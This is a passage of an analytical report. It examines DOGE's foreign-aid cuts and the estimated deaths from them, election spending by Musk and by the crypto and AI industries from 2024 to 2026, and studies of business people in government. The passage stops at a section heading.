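The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from Cavalcanti and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2025). They found that death rates in 133 countries and territories between 2001 and 2021 were lower when countries received more USAID money per person, after allowing for differences such as income and education. They then projected that continuing the cuts until 2030 would lead to about 14 million extra deaths (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

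This projection assumes that the aid caused the lower death rates, but countries that received more aid may have been improving for reasons the study did not measure. It also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money. If other donors or the countries' own governments replace some of it, fewer people will die than projected.

Moynihan cites an estimate by Brooke Nichols, an epidemiologist at Boston University, that the aid cuts have caused 600,000 deaths so far. Nichols multiplied the services lost by the number of deaths each service normally prevents. Her result also depends on how much of the lost care others provided. It is an estimate rather than a count of actual deaths, which many poor countries do not record reliably. The cuts also interrupted a programme of household surveys that had been one of the main sources of figures on child deaths.

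The administration denies that people have died. Rubio told Congress in May 2025 that no children were dying on his watch, and DOGE's account on X defended the cuts again in June 2026. The number of deaths is uncertain, but zero is not credible, because some patients could not replace lifesaving HIV drugs or treatment for severe malnutrition when the American money stopped.

Musk was only partly responsible for the cuts to foreign aid. Trump ordered a 90-day freeze on aid on his first day in office, before DOGE had done anything, so he would probably have cut aid without Musk. But DOGE dismantled USAID within weeks, leaving other donors and governments little time to prepare.

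### The case for DOGE

The White House says voters gave Trump a mandate to remove waste and that he has made significant progress. Its February 2025 order, *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (White House, 2025), promised a "critical transformation of the Federal bureaucracy", a broader aim than saving money. DOGE had some success by that standard. Strom (2026), in *Elon's Forgotten Success*, credits it with shrinking the bureaucracy, and the Cato Institute thinks Musk should look more favourably on the workforce cuts. Kupor said in November 2025 that DOGE's principles were "alive and well" even though it no longer had central leadership.

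A smaller workforce is an achievement for people who believe government does too much, but agencies still have almost all the same legal duties. The White House boasted of cutting 129 regulations for every new one, but even the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, said this had "not actually translated into governing less". Wayne Crews of the institute argued that lasting reform requires changing the laws and institutions that protect the bureaucracy.

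Musk also claimed that better payment systems could avoid as much as $200 billion a year in "zombie payments" (Barrow, 2025, *Elon Musk admits DOGE was only 'somewhat successful'*). That would be nearly 3% of federal spending. No saving close to that size appears in the official figures for 2025, though changes to payment systems could take longer to have their full effect.

Several of DOGE's critics share its stated aim of modernising government. Moynihan thought the idea behind it was "not a bad one". Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve government, told Bogardus and Waldman that agencies' technology is badly outdated and that the renamed Digital Service could be a helpful legacy. But DOGE pushed experienced technologists out of government and weakened Direct File, a free online system for filing tax returns. In India, by contrast, Nandan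 Nilekani had put engineers alongside senior civil servants and built a new system with them.

The choice of targets also makes it harder to see DOGE as a neutral search for waste. Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, found that agencies with a liberal reputation suffered disproportionately. Bellodi and Lee, in research cited by Moynihan, found that companies that donated to Republicans were less likely to lose contracts than those that donated to Democrats. The two groups may do different kinds of work, so the difference alone doesn't prove that DOGE favoured Republican donors.

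### The July 2026 expiry

Musk left at the end of May 2025, when his 130 days as a temporary government employee ran out, and soon fell out publicly with Trump. Cabinet secretaries had already persuaded Trump to give them the final word on cuts in their own departments. In November Kupor said that DOGE "doesn't exist".

DOGE's temporary organisation reached its legal end date on 4 July 2026. Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, noted that DOGE continued to shape the government. Under Trump's original order, the expiry would not cancel the order's other provisions, which include the DOGE teams and their access to data. The US DOGE Service still exists, and several former DOGE staff now redesign government websites at another temporary body, the National Design Studio.

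Days before DOGE expired, Vought told a congressional hearing, "We have no plans to do kind of a closing DOGE report."

In a December 2025 interview with Katie Miller, a former DOGE spokeswoman, Musk said DOGE had been "a little bit successful" and had stopped a lot of funding that made no sense. Asked whether he would do it again, he said he didn't think so. He said he would have worked on his companies instead, and protesters "wouldn't have been burning the cars".

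## Election spending by Musk and by the AI and cryptocurrency industries

Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help elect Donald Trump, who then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency. Cryptocurrency companies also spent heavily that year to defeat critics in Congress and reward allies. In 2026, two rival groups of AI donors copied the crypto industry's method.

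Donald Trump won in 2024, and the next year Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted. In the close races of 2026, Musk and both industries spent most of their money supporting candidates who lost. It is unclear how many votes the spending changed in either year. The crypto industry may have had more influence on legislators than on voters.

### Reid Hoffman's money in Alabama

In December 2017 the Democrat Doug Jones beat the Republican Roy Moore in a special Senate election in Alabama. A year later the New York Times reported that money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had paid for a deceptive online campaign against Moore. Hoffman had given $750,000 to a group called American Engagement Technologies, and about $100,000 of it went to the campaign.

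The people running it set up a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservative Alabamians and encouraged other conservatives in the state to write in another candidate. An internal report also described a "false flag" operation to make it look as if Russian accounts were promoting Moore on Twitter. Hoffman apologised in December 2018. He said he had not known what the group was doing, would not have paid for it if he had, and was embarrassed that he had failed to keep track of his money.

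The $100,000 project is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the write-in vote, though nobody measured its effect. Write-in votes totaled 22,852, more than Jones's winning margin of 21,924. But Alabama's senior Republican senator, Richard Shelby, had publicly said he would write in a name, and several women had accused Moore of pursuing them when they were teenagers. The two sides also spent about $50 million on the race.

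### Musk and the 2024 presidential election

Musk gave more than $291 million to help Trump and other Republicans in 2024, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). Most of it went through America PAC, the super PAC he had founded that year. Super PACs may not normally coordinate with candidates, but election regulators had just made an exception for door-to-door canvassing, so the Trump campaign could leave much of that work in the swing states to Musk's group. Each day, he also gave $1 million to a registered voter who had signed America PAC's petition. Prosecutors in Philadelphia called this an illegal lottery. His lawyers said the group chose the winners as spokespeople rather than at random, and a judge let the payments continue.

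Trump won all seven swing states, but he gained ground almost everywhere, including in states where Musk's canvassers did not work. Between 2020 and 2024, the margin moved towards Trump by about 6 percentage points nationally and by an average of about 3.5 points in the seven swing states.

Comparing states cannot separate the effect of Musk's money from that of Kamala Harris's campaign, which raised more than $1 billion and also concentrated on the swing states. Her spending may have held down Trump's gains there, and without Musk's money those gains might have been smaller still.

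America PAC could have measured its canvassers' effect with a randomised trial, as Facebook did with its voting notice, but it has not published one.

Musk gained influence in Washington whether or not he won Trump any votes. A president who believes a donor helped elect him has a reason to reward the donor.

### The Wisconsin court race and the America Party

Musk's next large effort was in Wisconsin, where voters elect state Supreme Court judges. In April 2025 a conservative, Brad Schimel, ran against a liberal, Susan Crawford, for the seat that would decide which side had a majority. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help Schimel. Two days before the vote, he travelled to Green Bay and gave two voters cheques for $1 million each.

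Crawford won by 10 points, 55% to 45%. In Wisconsin's election for state schools superintendent the same day, the candidate backed by Republicans, Brittany Kinser, lost by about 6 points. The conservative Musk helped therefore lost by roughly 4 points more than Kinser, who ran without his help.

Some of that gap may have nothing to do with Musk. Crawford's supporters also spent heavily, in what became the most expensive court race in American history, and the schools race had an incumbent and different issues. Many people voted in the court race but left the schools race blank. But Democrats had made Musk a central theme of their campaign, so his involvement could have helped turn out their voters. Conservatives had lost the previous race for a seat on the court, in 2023, by 11 points. Comparing the two court results gives no indication that spending more than $20 million improved Schimel's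 result.

In May, Musk said that he would do "a lot less" political spending. In July, after falling out with Trump over a tax and spending law, he announced a new party, the America Party. He proposed to contest only two or three Senate seats and eight to ten House districts, so that the party's support would not be spread too thinly to win anywhere, as Ross Perot's had been. Winning those seats might be enough to hold the deciding votes in a closely divided Congress. Musk never carried out the plan. By late August the Wall Street Journal was reporting that he had put it aside, and he later returned to funding Republicans.

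### Musk's money in 2026

Musk had given $445.6 million to Republican causes by 14 October 2026, according to Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*. The true total is higher, because this leaves out later gifts and money for groups that don't report to federal regulators. Nearly all of it went to three super PACs:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
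|---|---|---|
| America PAC | $216 million | Getting Republican voters to the polls |
| Senate Leadership Fund | $168 million | Electing Republican senators |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | $30 million | Keeping the Republican majority in the House |

More than $200 million was for the Texas Senate race alone. The Republican, Ken Paxton, lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in the state since 1988. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress.

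Paxton's weakness as a fundraiser helps explain why so much spending had so little effect. In the third quarter, he raised $18 million and Talarico raised $64 million. In the last weeks before an election, federal law entitles candidates to a television station's lowest advertising rates, but super PACs have to pay whatever the station charges. Talarico therefore got more airtime per dollar than Musk did. Advertising spending in the race passed $500 million, and by then few Texans were probably learning anything new from another advertisement.

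Talarico also campaigned against Musk's spending, telling voters that Musk was "trying to buy Texas". It is hard to know whether this helped. Mesa notes that many Texans still admired Musk as an entrepreneur, and the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, lost on the same day after receiving only $5.5 million from Musk. Reid Hoffman had spent $16.5 million to support Talarico, but his claim to credit for the victory is no stronger than Musk's claim to credit for Trump's.

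The national mood was against Musk's candidates everywhere. Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that it was over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested before the vote. Donors to Republicans in races that looked even were therefore backing candidates who were already behind.

Musk told a New York Times conference in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending, but added that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". That may be true, but the results cannot show what would have happened without his money. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost, according to a BBC count cited in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026). Musk also antagonized the Democrats, who have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump when they take control of Congress in January.

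### How Fairshake worked in 2024

The crypto industry took a more calculated approach than Musk. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, got most of its money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Fairshake ran two sister groups, Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats.

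Fairshake's strategy began with raising a very large sum and letting everyone in Congress know about it. It then attacked a few well-known critics of the industry, spending $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It also helped allies in both parties, many of whom were almost certain to win.

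The advertisements attacked or praised candidates on subjects that voters cared about more than crypto. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* points out that they rarely argued that crypto was important. This makes sense if the real audience was other politicians, who knew where the money came from and could see what had happened to Brown and Porter.

Brown and Porter both lost, and Fairshake said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The evidence for these claims is weak. Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Trump won by 11, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. He needed an unusually large number of Trump's voters to win, and might have lost even if the crypto industry had spent nothing. In California the top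 two candidates went on to the general election. Porter came third with about 15% of the vote, less than half the share of the candidate in second place, so even a large effect from the advertisements would not have changed her result.

### The crypto law of 2025

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers *stablecoins*, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with safe assets, such as cash and short-term government debt. The industry wanted the law because clear rules would make banks and large companies more willing to use its products.

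The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 senators must agree to end debate on most legislation. Democrats blocked it in May, then allowed it to proceed after negotiating changes. It passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122, with 102 Democrats in favour.

It is unclear whether Fairshake's money won those votes. The timing fits, and Democrats from competitive states had reason to remember what had happened to Brown. But Trump had promised to support the industry, his own family was in the crypto business, and Republicans controlled both chambers. In May 2024, before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats had also sided with the industry by voting for a broader crypto bill. By then Fairshake had already spent against Porter and had far more in the bank, so some of the 71 may have been thinking of their own next election.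 Others may have thought that clear rules were better than none.

A good test would compare legislators whom Fairshake could credibly threaten with similar ones whom it could not, such as members about to retire, and see whether their votes on crypto diverged after 2023. The money probably increased the Democratic vote, but it is impossible to say by how much without such a study.

The crypto industry's influence had limits even before it lost at the polls in 2026. It also wanted the Clarity Act, which would set rules for the rest of the crypto market, but the Senate blocked the bill that September, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

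### Two AI networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and openly copied Fairshake. The two shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto (Fortune, 2025). A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Each network has one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
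| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards on AI |
| Prominent backers | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Position of the AI company | OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC | Anthropic has given millions to a linked non-profit, on condition that none of it goes on elections |

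Supporters of Leading the Future argue that bad policy could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, weakening its economy and national security. Public First's supporters think that AI companies will not take enough care unless the law requires it. Both networks agree that AI needs some rules, and Vlasto told Axios that Leading the Future wanted "strong and smart guardrails" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). They disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether states may write their own.

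OpenAI and Anthropic both keep some formal distance from the campaigning. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that the company has not given to candidates either, but its president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. The condition on Anthropic's gift keeps the company's own money out of elections, but a non-profit that receives money for other work may find it easier to raise or free up funds for campaigning.

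By late June, the side that favours stricter regulation had spent nearly $28 million and the other side $22 million, according to figures from the publication Transformer cited in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Most of the difference came from one congressional district in Manhattan.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-authored the RAISE Act, which requires the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, which is so Democratic that the real contest was the party's June primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First and other groups that favour regulation spent considerably more to help him.

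Reports differ on how much more, partly because they count different groups:

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg (all groups favouring regulation) | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |
| Stan (the two networks) | About $15 million | More than $8.1 million | About $23 million |
| Sledge (the two networks) | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million |

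The middle row comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the last row comes from Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which used federal records. By Sledge's figures, this primary accounted for about 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries nationwide.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

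Public First failed to elect its candidate. Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost, but the seat went to Lasher, who has similar views on regulation. It is also doubtful that the network's attacks caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. A critic of Leading the Future told Axios that the backlash against its advertisements had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning. That could be true, but his own campaign or the $15 million or more spent in support of him could also explain the close result.

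### South Carolina and the votes on data centres

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found at the end of October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, and Molly White, who runs the database Tech Influence Watch, counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham in the primary runoff and general election. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

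Public First's general election record was mixed too. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Alabama it put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, a Republican who won the nomination but lost in November, although the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on four losing Republican Senate candidates, in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Public First nevertheless described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

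On the same day, voters opposed AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Residents worry about the electricity and water these buildings use. The figure overstates how unpopular data centres are nationally, because most places with one never held a vote and opponents are more likely to force a vote where they are already strong. The results are still a bad sign for candidates whose rivals can link them to the industry.

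AI probably did not decide most of these elections. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen faster than any other issue. The year Republicans lost in South Carolina, they also lost in Texas, Ohio and Iowa, and the AI networks had little to do with most of those defeats.

### Fairshake's 92% win rate

The crypto industry's most expensive race of 2026 was in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown was running for the state's other Senate seat. Crypto super PACs spent more than $40 million supporting his opponent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million attacking Brown, but Brown won. His win casts doubt on Fairshake's claim that crypto money ended his career in 2024, because the industry spent more against him in 2026. The national swing towards the Democrats between the two elections better explains why he lost the first and won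 the second.

Fairshake still reported a success. It said that it had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races where it spent money:

86 ÷ 93 ≈ 92%.

White, a longstanding critic of the crypto industry, separated the easy races from the hard ones in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She calls a race competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning towards one side, as White, in *Election results*, explains. Her totals differ from Fairshake's by one race and two wins:

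| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's overall win rate is high because 74 of its 92 races were safe, so it would have reached 80% even if it had lost every competitive race. The rate counts a small cheque to a certain winner the same as $64 million in Ohio. Measured by money, the record is much worse, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to losing causes.

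Giving to safe candidates is a normal way to reward friends and get to know people who are almost certain to be in Congress, but their wins are not evidence that the money works, since they would probably have won anyway. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, also favored safe candidates in its 2024 endorsements. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that 27 of the 39 candidates it endorsed had at least a 90% chance of winning beforehand.

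The 56% is a fairer number, but it doesn't measure the effect of the money either. If each of the 18 competitive races were an even contest and Fairshake's spending changed nothing, its candidates would win nine on average, and they would win ten or more about 41% of the time by luck alone. Its record of ten wins is therefore about what one would expect if the spending had no effect.

The win rate is also compatible with the donor having had some influence. Fairshake spent about $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats in a year when close races tended to go to Democrats, so its candidates might have done worse without help. A win rate would also miss most of the benefit. If advertising improves a candidate's margin by 1 point, someone who would have lost by 4 points loses by 3, which still counts as a defeat. The result changes only for a candidate who would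 have lost by less than a point. To find the effect, researchers would have to compare margins in similar races with and without the money.

The crypto industry did better in primaries. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries, including $30.8 million backing winners. In Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, they spent nearly $8 million to help Andy Barr, while Musk gave $10 million to a group supporting his rival Nate Morris. Barr won the nomination and then the seat. Advertising may matter more in primaries because voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. But crypto groups spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won. AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on that state's Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to the Associated Press article *AI and Crypto spent nearly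 $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026).

### Whether the money sways legislators instead

In October 2026, a month before the election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman had just told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) attributed the decision to pressure from employees, so the decision was not necessarily a judgement about what the money could achieve. In *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, Dayen (2026) wrote that the industry was also cautious because its support might hurt a candidate more than it helped.

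Defenders of the spending say that it also influences other politicians, which these verdicts leave out. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future used its attack on Bores to warn legislators that anyone who pushes AI regulation without consulting the industry may face millions of dollars in advertising. Public First used its spending to show them that they could expect help if that happened. On this view, both networks could have benefited from their spending in New York even though Bores lost. Kovacevich thought in June that it was too early to call either strategy a complete success or failure.

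The argument deserves to be taken seriously because a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. If a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid a fight, election results won't show it. Its defenders' best example is the 2025 crypto law, which Fairshake got without persuading voters to care about crypto.

Almost any election result fits the argument that this spending influences legislators, because its supporters can say the money worked if the favoured candidate wins and sent a signal if the candidate loses. Testing the argument would require looking at what legislators did, for example whether state lawmakers proposed fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores, and whether any drop was larger than for bills on subjects that attracted no such money. The winner of that primary did not act as if he was intimidated.

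The threat of election spending also depends on a reputation for winning. In 2024 senators could see that crypto money had apparently ended Brown's career, but he will be back in the Senate in January 2027. The industry's super PACs still have about $90 million for the next election, after spending about $170 million of roughly $260 million in 2026. Leading the Future has just over $20 million.

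## What larger studies show about business people in politics and expertise outside its field

Whitman, Thaksin and Musk attracted attention because they were already famous. Studies of thousands of business people who ran for office with little national notice give a better idea of what usually happens. Business people in office tend to change what a government spends money on. The evidence that they make government cheaper or better run is mixed, and in Russia their own companies gained a great deal.

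Few of the business people in these studies founded technology companies. *America's Mayors* (Kirkland 2017) found a few heads of large companies among candidates for mayor, such as Michael Bloomberg, but many more people who ran restaurants, insurance agencies and funeral homes. The results apply to technology founders only if running businesses like these teaches similar lessons about government to running a software company, which the studies do not test.

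### Why researchers look at close elections

Simply comparing places that elected a business person with places that did not would be misleading. *Do Businessmen Make Good Governors?* (Neumeier 2018) found that American governors with a business background tend to take office when a state's economy and budget are in trouble. A state in a slump often recovers under any governor, and a business person who is in office at the time gets the credit.

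Most of the research therefore compares places where a business person narrowly won with places where one narrowly lost, a method economists call a *regression discontinuity design*. For example, a shop owner might beat a teacher by 50.5% to 49.5% in one city, while another shop owner loses to a teacher by the same margin elsewhere. Chance events such as a rainstorm can decide races this close, so the two groups of places should be much alike apart from who won. Researchers can then use later differences in spending or unemployment to estimate the effect of electing a business person, almost as in a randomised trial.

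Even if luck decides who wins a close race, people don't end up in business careers at random. A shop owner may also be richer than a teacher, or more likely to be a Republican, and either could explain a difference in policy. A business candidate may also have needed some unusual strength to draw level with a more experienced opponent. Comparing close races therefore measures the effect of electing the kind of person who moves from business into politics, not the effect of business experience alone.

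### American governors, mayors and city councils

The most favourable findings about business people in politics concern governors. Neumeier found that incomes grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster under governors who had been business leaders, and that unemployment was 0.6 percentage points lower. Over a four-year term, the extra growth would leave incomes about 2% higher. An earlier version of the study, Neumeier (2015), reported that the advantage increased with time in office.

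Neumeier compared business governors with others whose states had looked similar beforehand, rather than using close elections. This accounts for an earlier slump that shows up in the statistics, but not for everything that might lead a state to choose a business person. For example, if voters and legislators had already decided to change course, the economy might have improved under a different governor too.

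Kirkland collected data on the careers of the leading candidates in 1,217 mayoral elections in 248 cities between 1950 and 2007. About 32% of the winners were business owners or executives, and in 520 of the elections a business owner or executive ran against someone from another occupation. Beach and Jones (2016), in *Business as usual*, studied city councils in California, where the ballot usually lists each candidate's occupation instead of a party. Of the 14,232 people who ran between 1995 and 2011, about 31% came from business.

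The table gives the estimated effect of narrowly electing a business person. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and Kirkland's amounts are per resident in 2000 dollars.

| Study | Outcome | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland | Total spending | +$103 | −$207 to +$413 |
| Kirkland | Roads | +$90 | +$5 to +$175 |
| Kirkland | Housing and community development | −$27 | −$50 to −$4 |
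| Beach and Jones | Total spending per resident | −3% | −11% to +7% |
| Beach and Jones | Chance that revenue exceeds spending | −2.2 points | −6.9 to +2.5 |
| Beach and Jones | Unemployment rate | −0.2 points | −0.6 to +0.2 |

Business mayors did not shrink city government, but they apparently moved money from housing, which mostly helps poorer residents, to roads. The housing cut is large relative to the average of $52 per resident that cities spent on it. Kirkland tested ten kinds of spending. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as clear as the housing one about 19% of the time. But the housing result held up under several other methods. The journal version, *Business owners and executives as politicians* (2021), reports the same shift and finds that a business background is not just a proxy for being a Republican.

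Beach and Jones found that having business people on California's city councils had no clear effect on anything they measured. The result was the same in large cities, in cities with money troubles and in the last two years of a councillor's term. Voters were neither more nor less likely to support business people at the next election, so residents don't seem to have noticed benefits that didn't show up in the accounts.

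However, the ranges in the table are wide enough to include an 11% cut in spending and a fall in unemployment about as large as Neumeier's. A Californian councillor is usually one of five, and most cities hire a professional manager to run services, so a former chief executive on the council votes on policy but has little to manage.

### Brazilian mayors, who run their own administrations

Brazil is a better test of management skill because its mayors run the local administration themselves. *How Do Business Owners Run Governments?* (Martinez, 2024) used a national register to identify business owners and compared municipalities where they narrowly won in 2016 and 2020 with those where they narrowly lost. Where business owners won, revenue per resident was 7.5% lower and spending was 8% lower.

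Local taxes did not fall. Martinez traces the shortfall to lost grants that state and federal politicians award at their discretion. Business mayors applied for these grants as often as other mayors, but their rejection rate was 3 percentage points higher, which cost a municipality about $40,000 on average. Winning a grant requires legislative allies as well as a competent application, and Martinez concludes that the business owners lacked political skill.

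Residents apparently were not harmed. An index of infant deaths, vaccinations, antenatal visits and hospital beds did not change significantly, and private employment rose slightly. Providing the same services for 8% less money is a success, unless the harm appears only after a mayor's term ends.

The success is harder to credit to good management. Martinez expected skilled managers to keep more of their staff or recruit better-educated people, but the business owners did neither. They had learned to manage under different rules. A Brazilian mayor can appoint temporary staff freely, but permanent employees are hired by examination and are very difficult to dismiss after three years.

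### Gains for the politicians' own companies

In *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, Szakonyi (2017) followed 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional and local legislatures between 2004 and 2013. A director's victory raised the firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over one term. The firms gained through access to officials, and they gained less where many other business people had also won seats.

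In *Private Sector Policymaking*, Szakonyi (2018) examined how more than 33,000 Russian mayors and legislators governed. Business people spent more on roads and transport, as in Kirkland's cities, but did not change health and education spending or reduce deficits. They also chose contractors by less competitive methods, particularly in construction, where corruption is common. Szakonyi concludes that they "make government run for business, rather than like a business".

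Similar but smaller gains appear in less corrupt countries. *Executives in Politics* looked at the share prices of American companies whose executives won federal office. Prices rose 1.4% more than expected within three days of the election, worth about $200 million to an average company in the sample. Shares in competing companies also rose, which suggests investors expected policies that would help the whole industry. A politician can favour an industry out of honest belief. In Congress, business people were more likely than other members, even those of their own party, to vote for bills that companies supported and against bills that unions supported. *Executives in Politics* also cites research on Thailand's 2001 election, which brought Thaksin to power. The market value of the winning tycoons' companies rose substantially.

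*The Economic Consequences of Businesspeople in Politics* (Potrafke, 2024) reviews research on business politicians at every level of government. They generally spent more on infrastructure and less on transfers such as welfare payments, and they promoted market reforms. The findings on deficits conflict. *I was in the world of business for 25 years* reports that, unlike Szakonyi's Russian politicians, national leaders from business were more likely to reduce deficits, usually by cutting spending.

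### Candidates who pay for their own campaigns

People who like the idea of a business person in office don't necessarily vote for one. In a Gallup poll cited by Beach and Jones, 81% of Americans thought business or management experience would make for better government. Pew Research Center's *Would electing more officials from different backgrounds improve policy?* (2024) found that only a third of people across 24 countries thought more business people in office would improve policy. In elections, Adams, Lascher and Martin found that business candidates did significantly worse than candidates with a political background, though small-business owners did better than other business people.

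Whitman's expensive defeat was typical. Steen, in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections*, found that the vast majority of self-funded candidates lose. Other counts agree:

- In American state elections over nine years, 11% of self-funded candidates won, according to an institute's figures in Poynter (2010).
- Self-funded candidates won 24% of their races in 2012 and 12.5% in 2016, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Where Self-Funders Go Wrong*.
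- In 2026 a record 69 candidates for federal office spent more than $1 million each of their own money. About two-thirds had lost before the general election, NOTUS's *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026) reported in September.

David Trone, a wine retailer and former congressman, spent about $25 million on a House primary in Maryland in 2026 and lost by 7 points. Two years earlier he had put almost $63 million into a Senate primary and lost by 10, according to Brookings' *Are the very rich taking over American politics?*

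Steen also found that the chance of winning tends to fall as a candidate's own spending rises. A candidate with little support from donors or party leaders has to pay for more of the campaign and would probably lose on a smaller budget too, so the pattern doesn't show that the money drives voters away. Candidates who raise money from others also gain supporters who have a reason to help them.

Wealthy people with more backing do better. Executives in the database used for *Executives in Politics* won 98 of their 167 campaigns for federal office (59%). Their own companies gave six times as much to them as to other candidates. According to *Billionaire Politicians*, by Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, more than 11% of billionaires worldwide have held or sought political office, and those who have done so have a strong record of winning. But the list includes billionaires from countries where elections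 are not free.

### How little campaigns persuade voters

Self-funded candidates and donors like Musk both pay for advertisements, phone calls and home visits, which seldom change how people vote in a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone, and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

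By the end of a general election, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard the main arguments. That is less true of primaries, where the crypto industry did better in 2026. The finding also applies only to persuasion, and reminding supporters to vote can work, as Facebook's notice did.

Later experiments on advertising found effects slightly above zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 political advertisements to about 34,000 people in 59 randomised trials, most of them during the 2016 presidential campaign. An advertisement moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points in surveys taken soon afterwards. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump that covered 2 million voters. The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but turnout rose by an estimated 0.4 points among people who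 leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by an estimated 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

An effect that size could decide a very close state, but it would not have saved most of the candidates Musk backed in 2026. Chatbots may be more persuasive, although the basic income experiment measured opinions about a policy rather than votes.

Careful testing can improve a campaign's results. Working America, a group linked to trade unions, ran small experiments early in 2016 to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. Kalla and Broockman reported that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. Technology companies test their products in much the same way, but Musk's America PAC has published no such test of its canvassing.

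### The argument that engineering skill should not transfer

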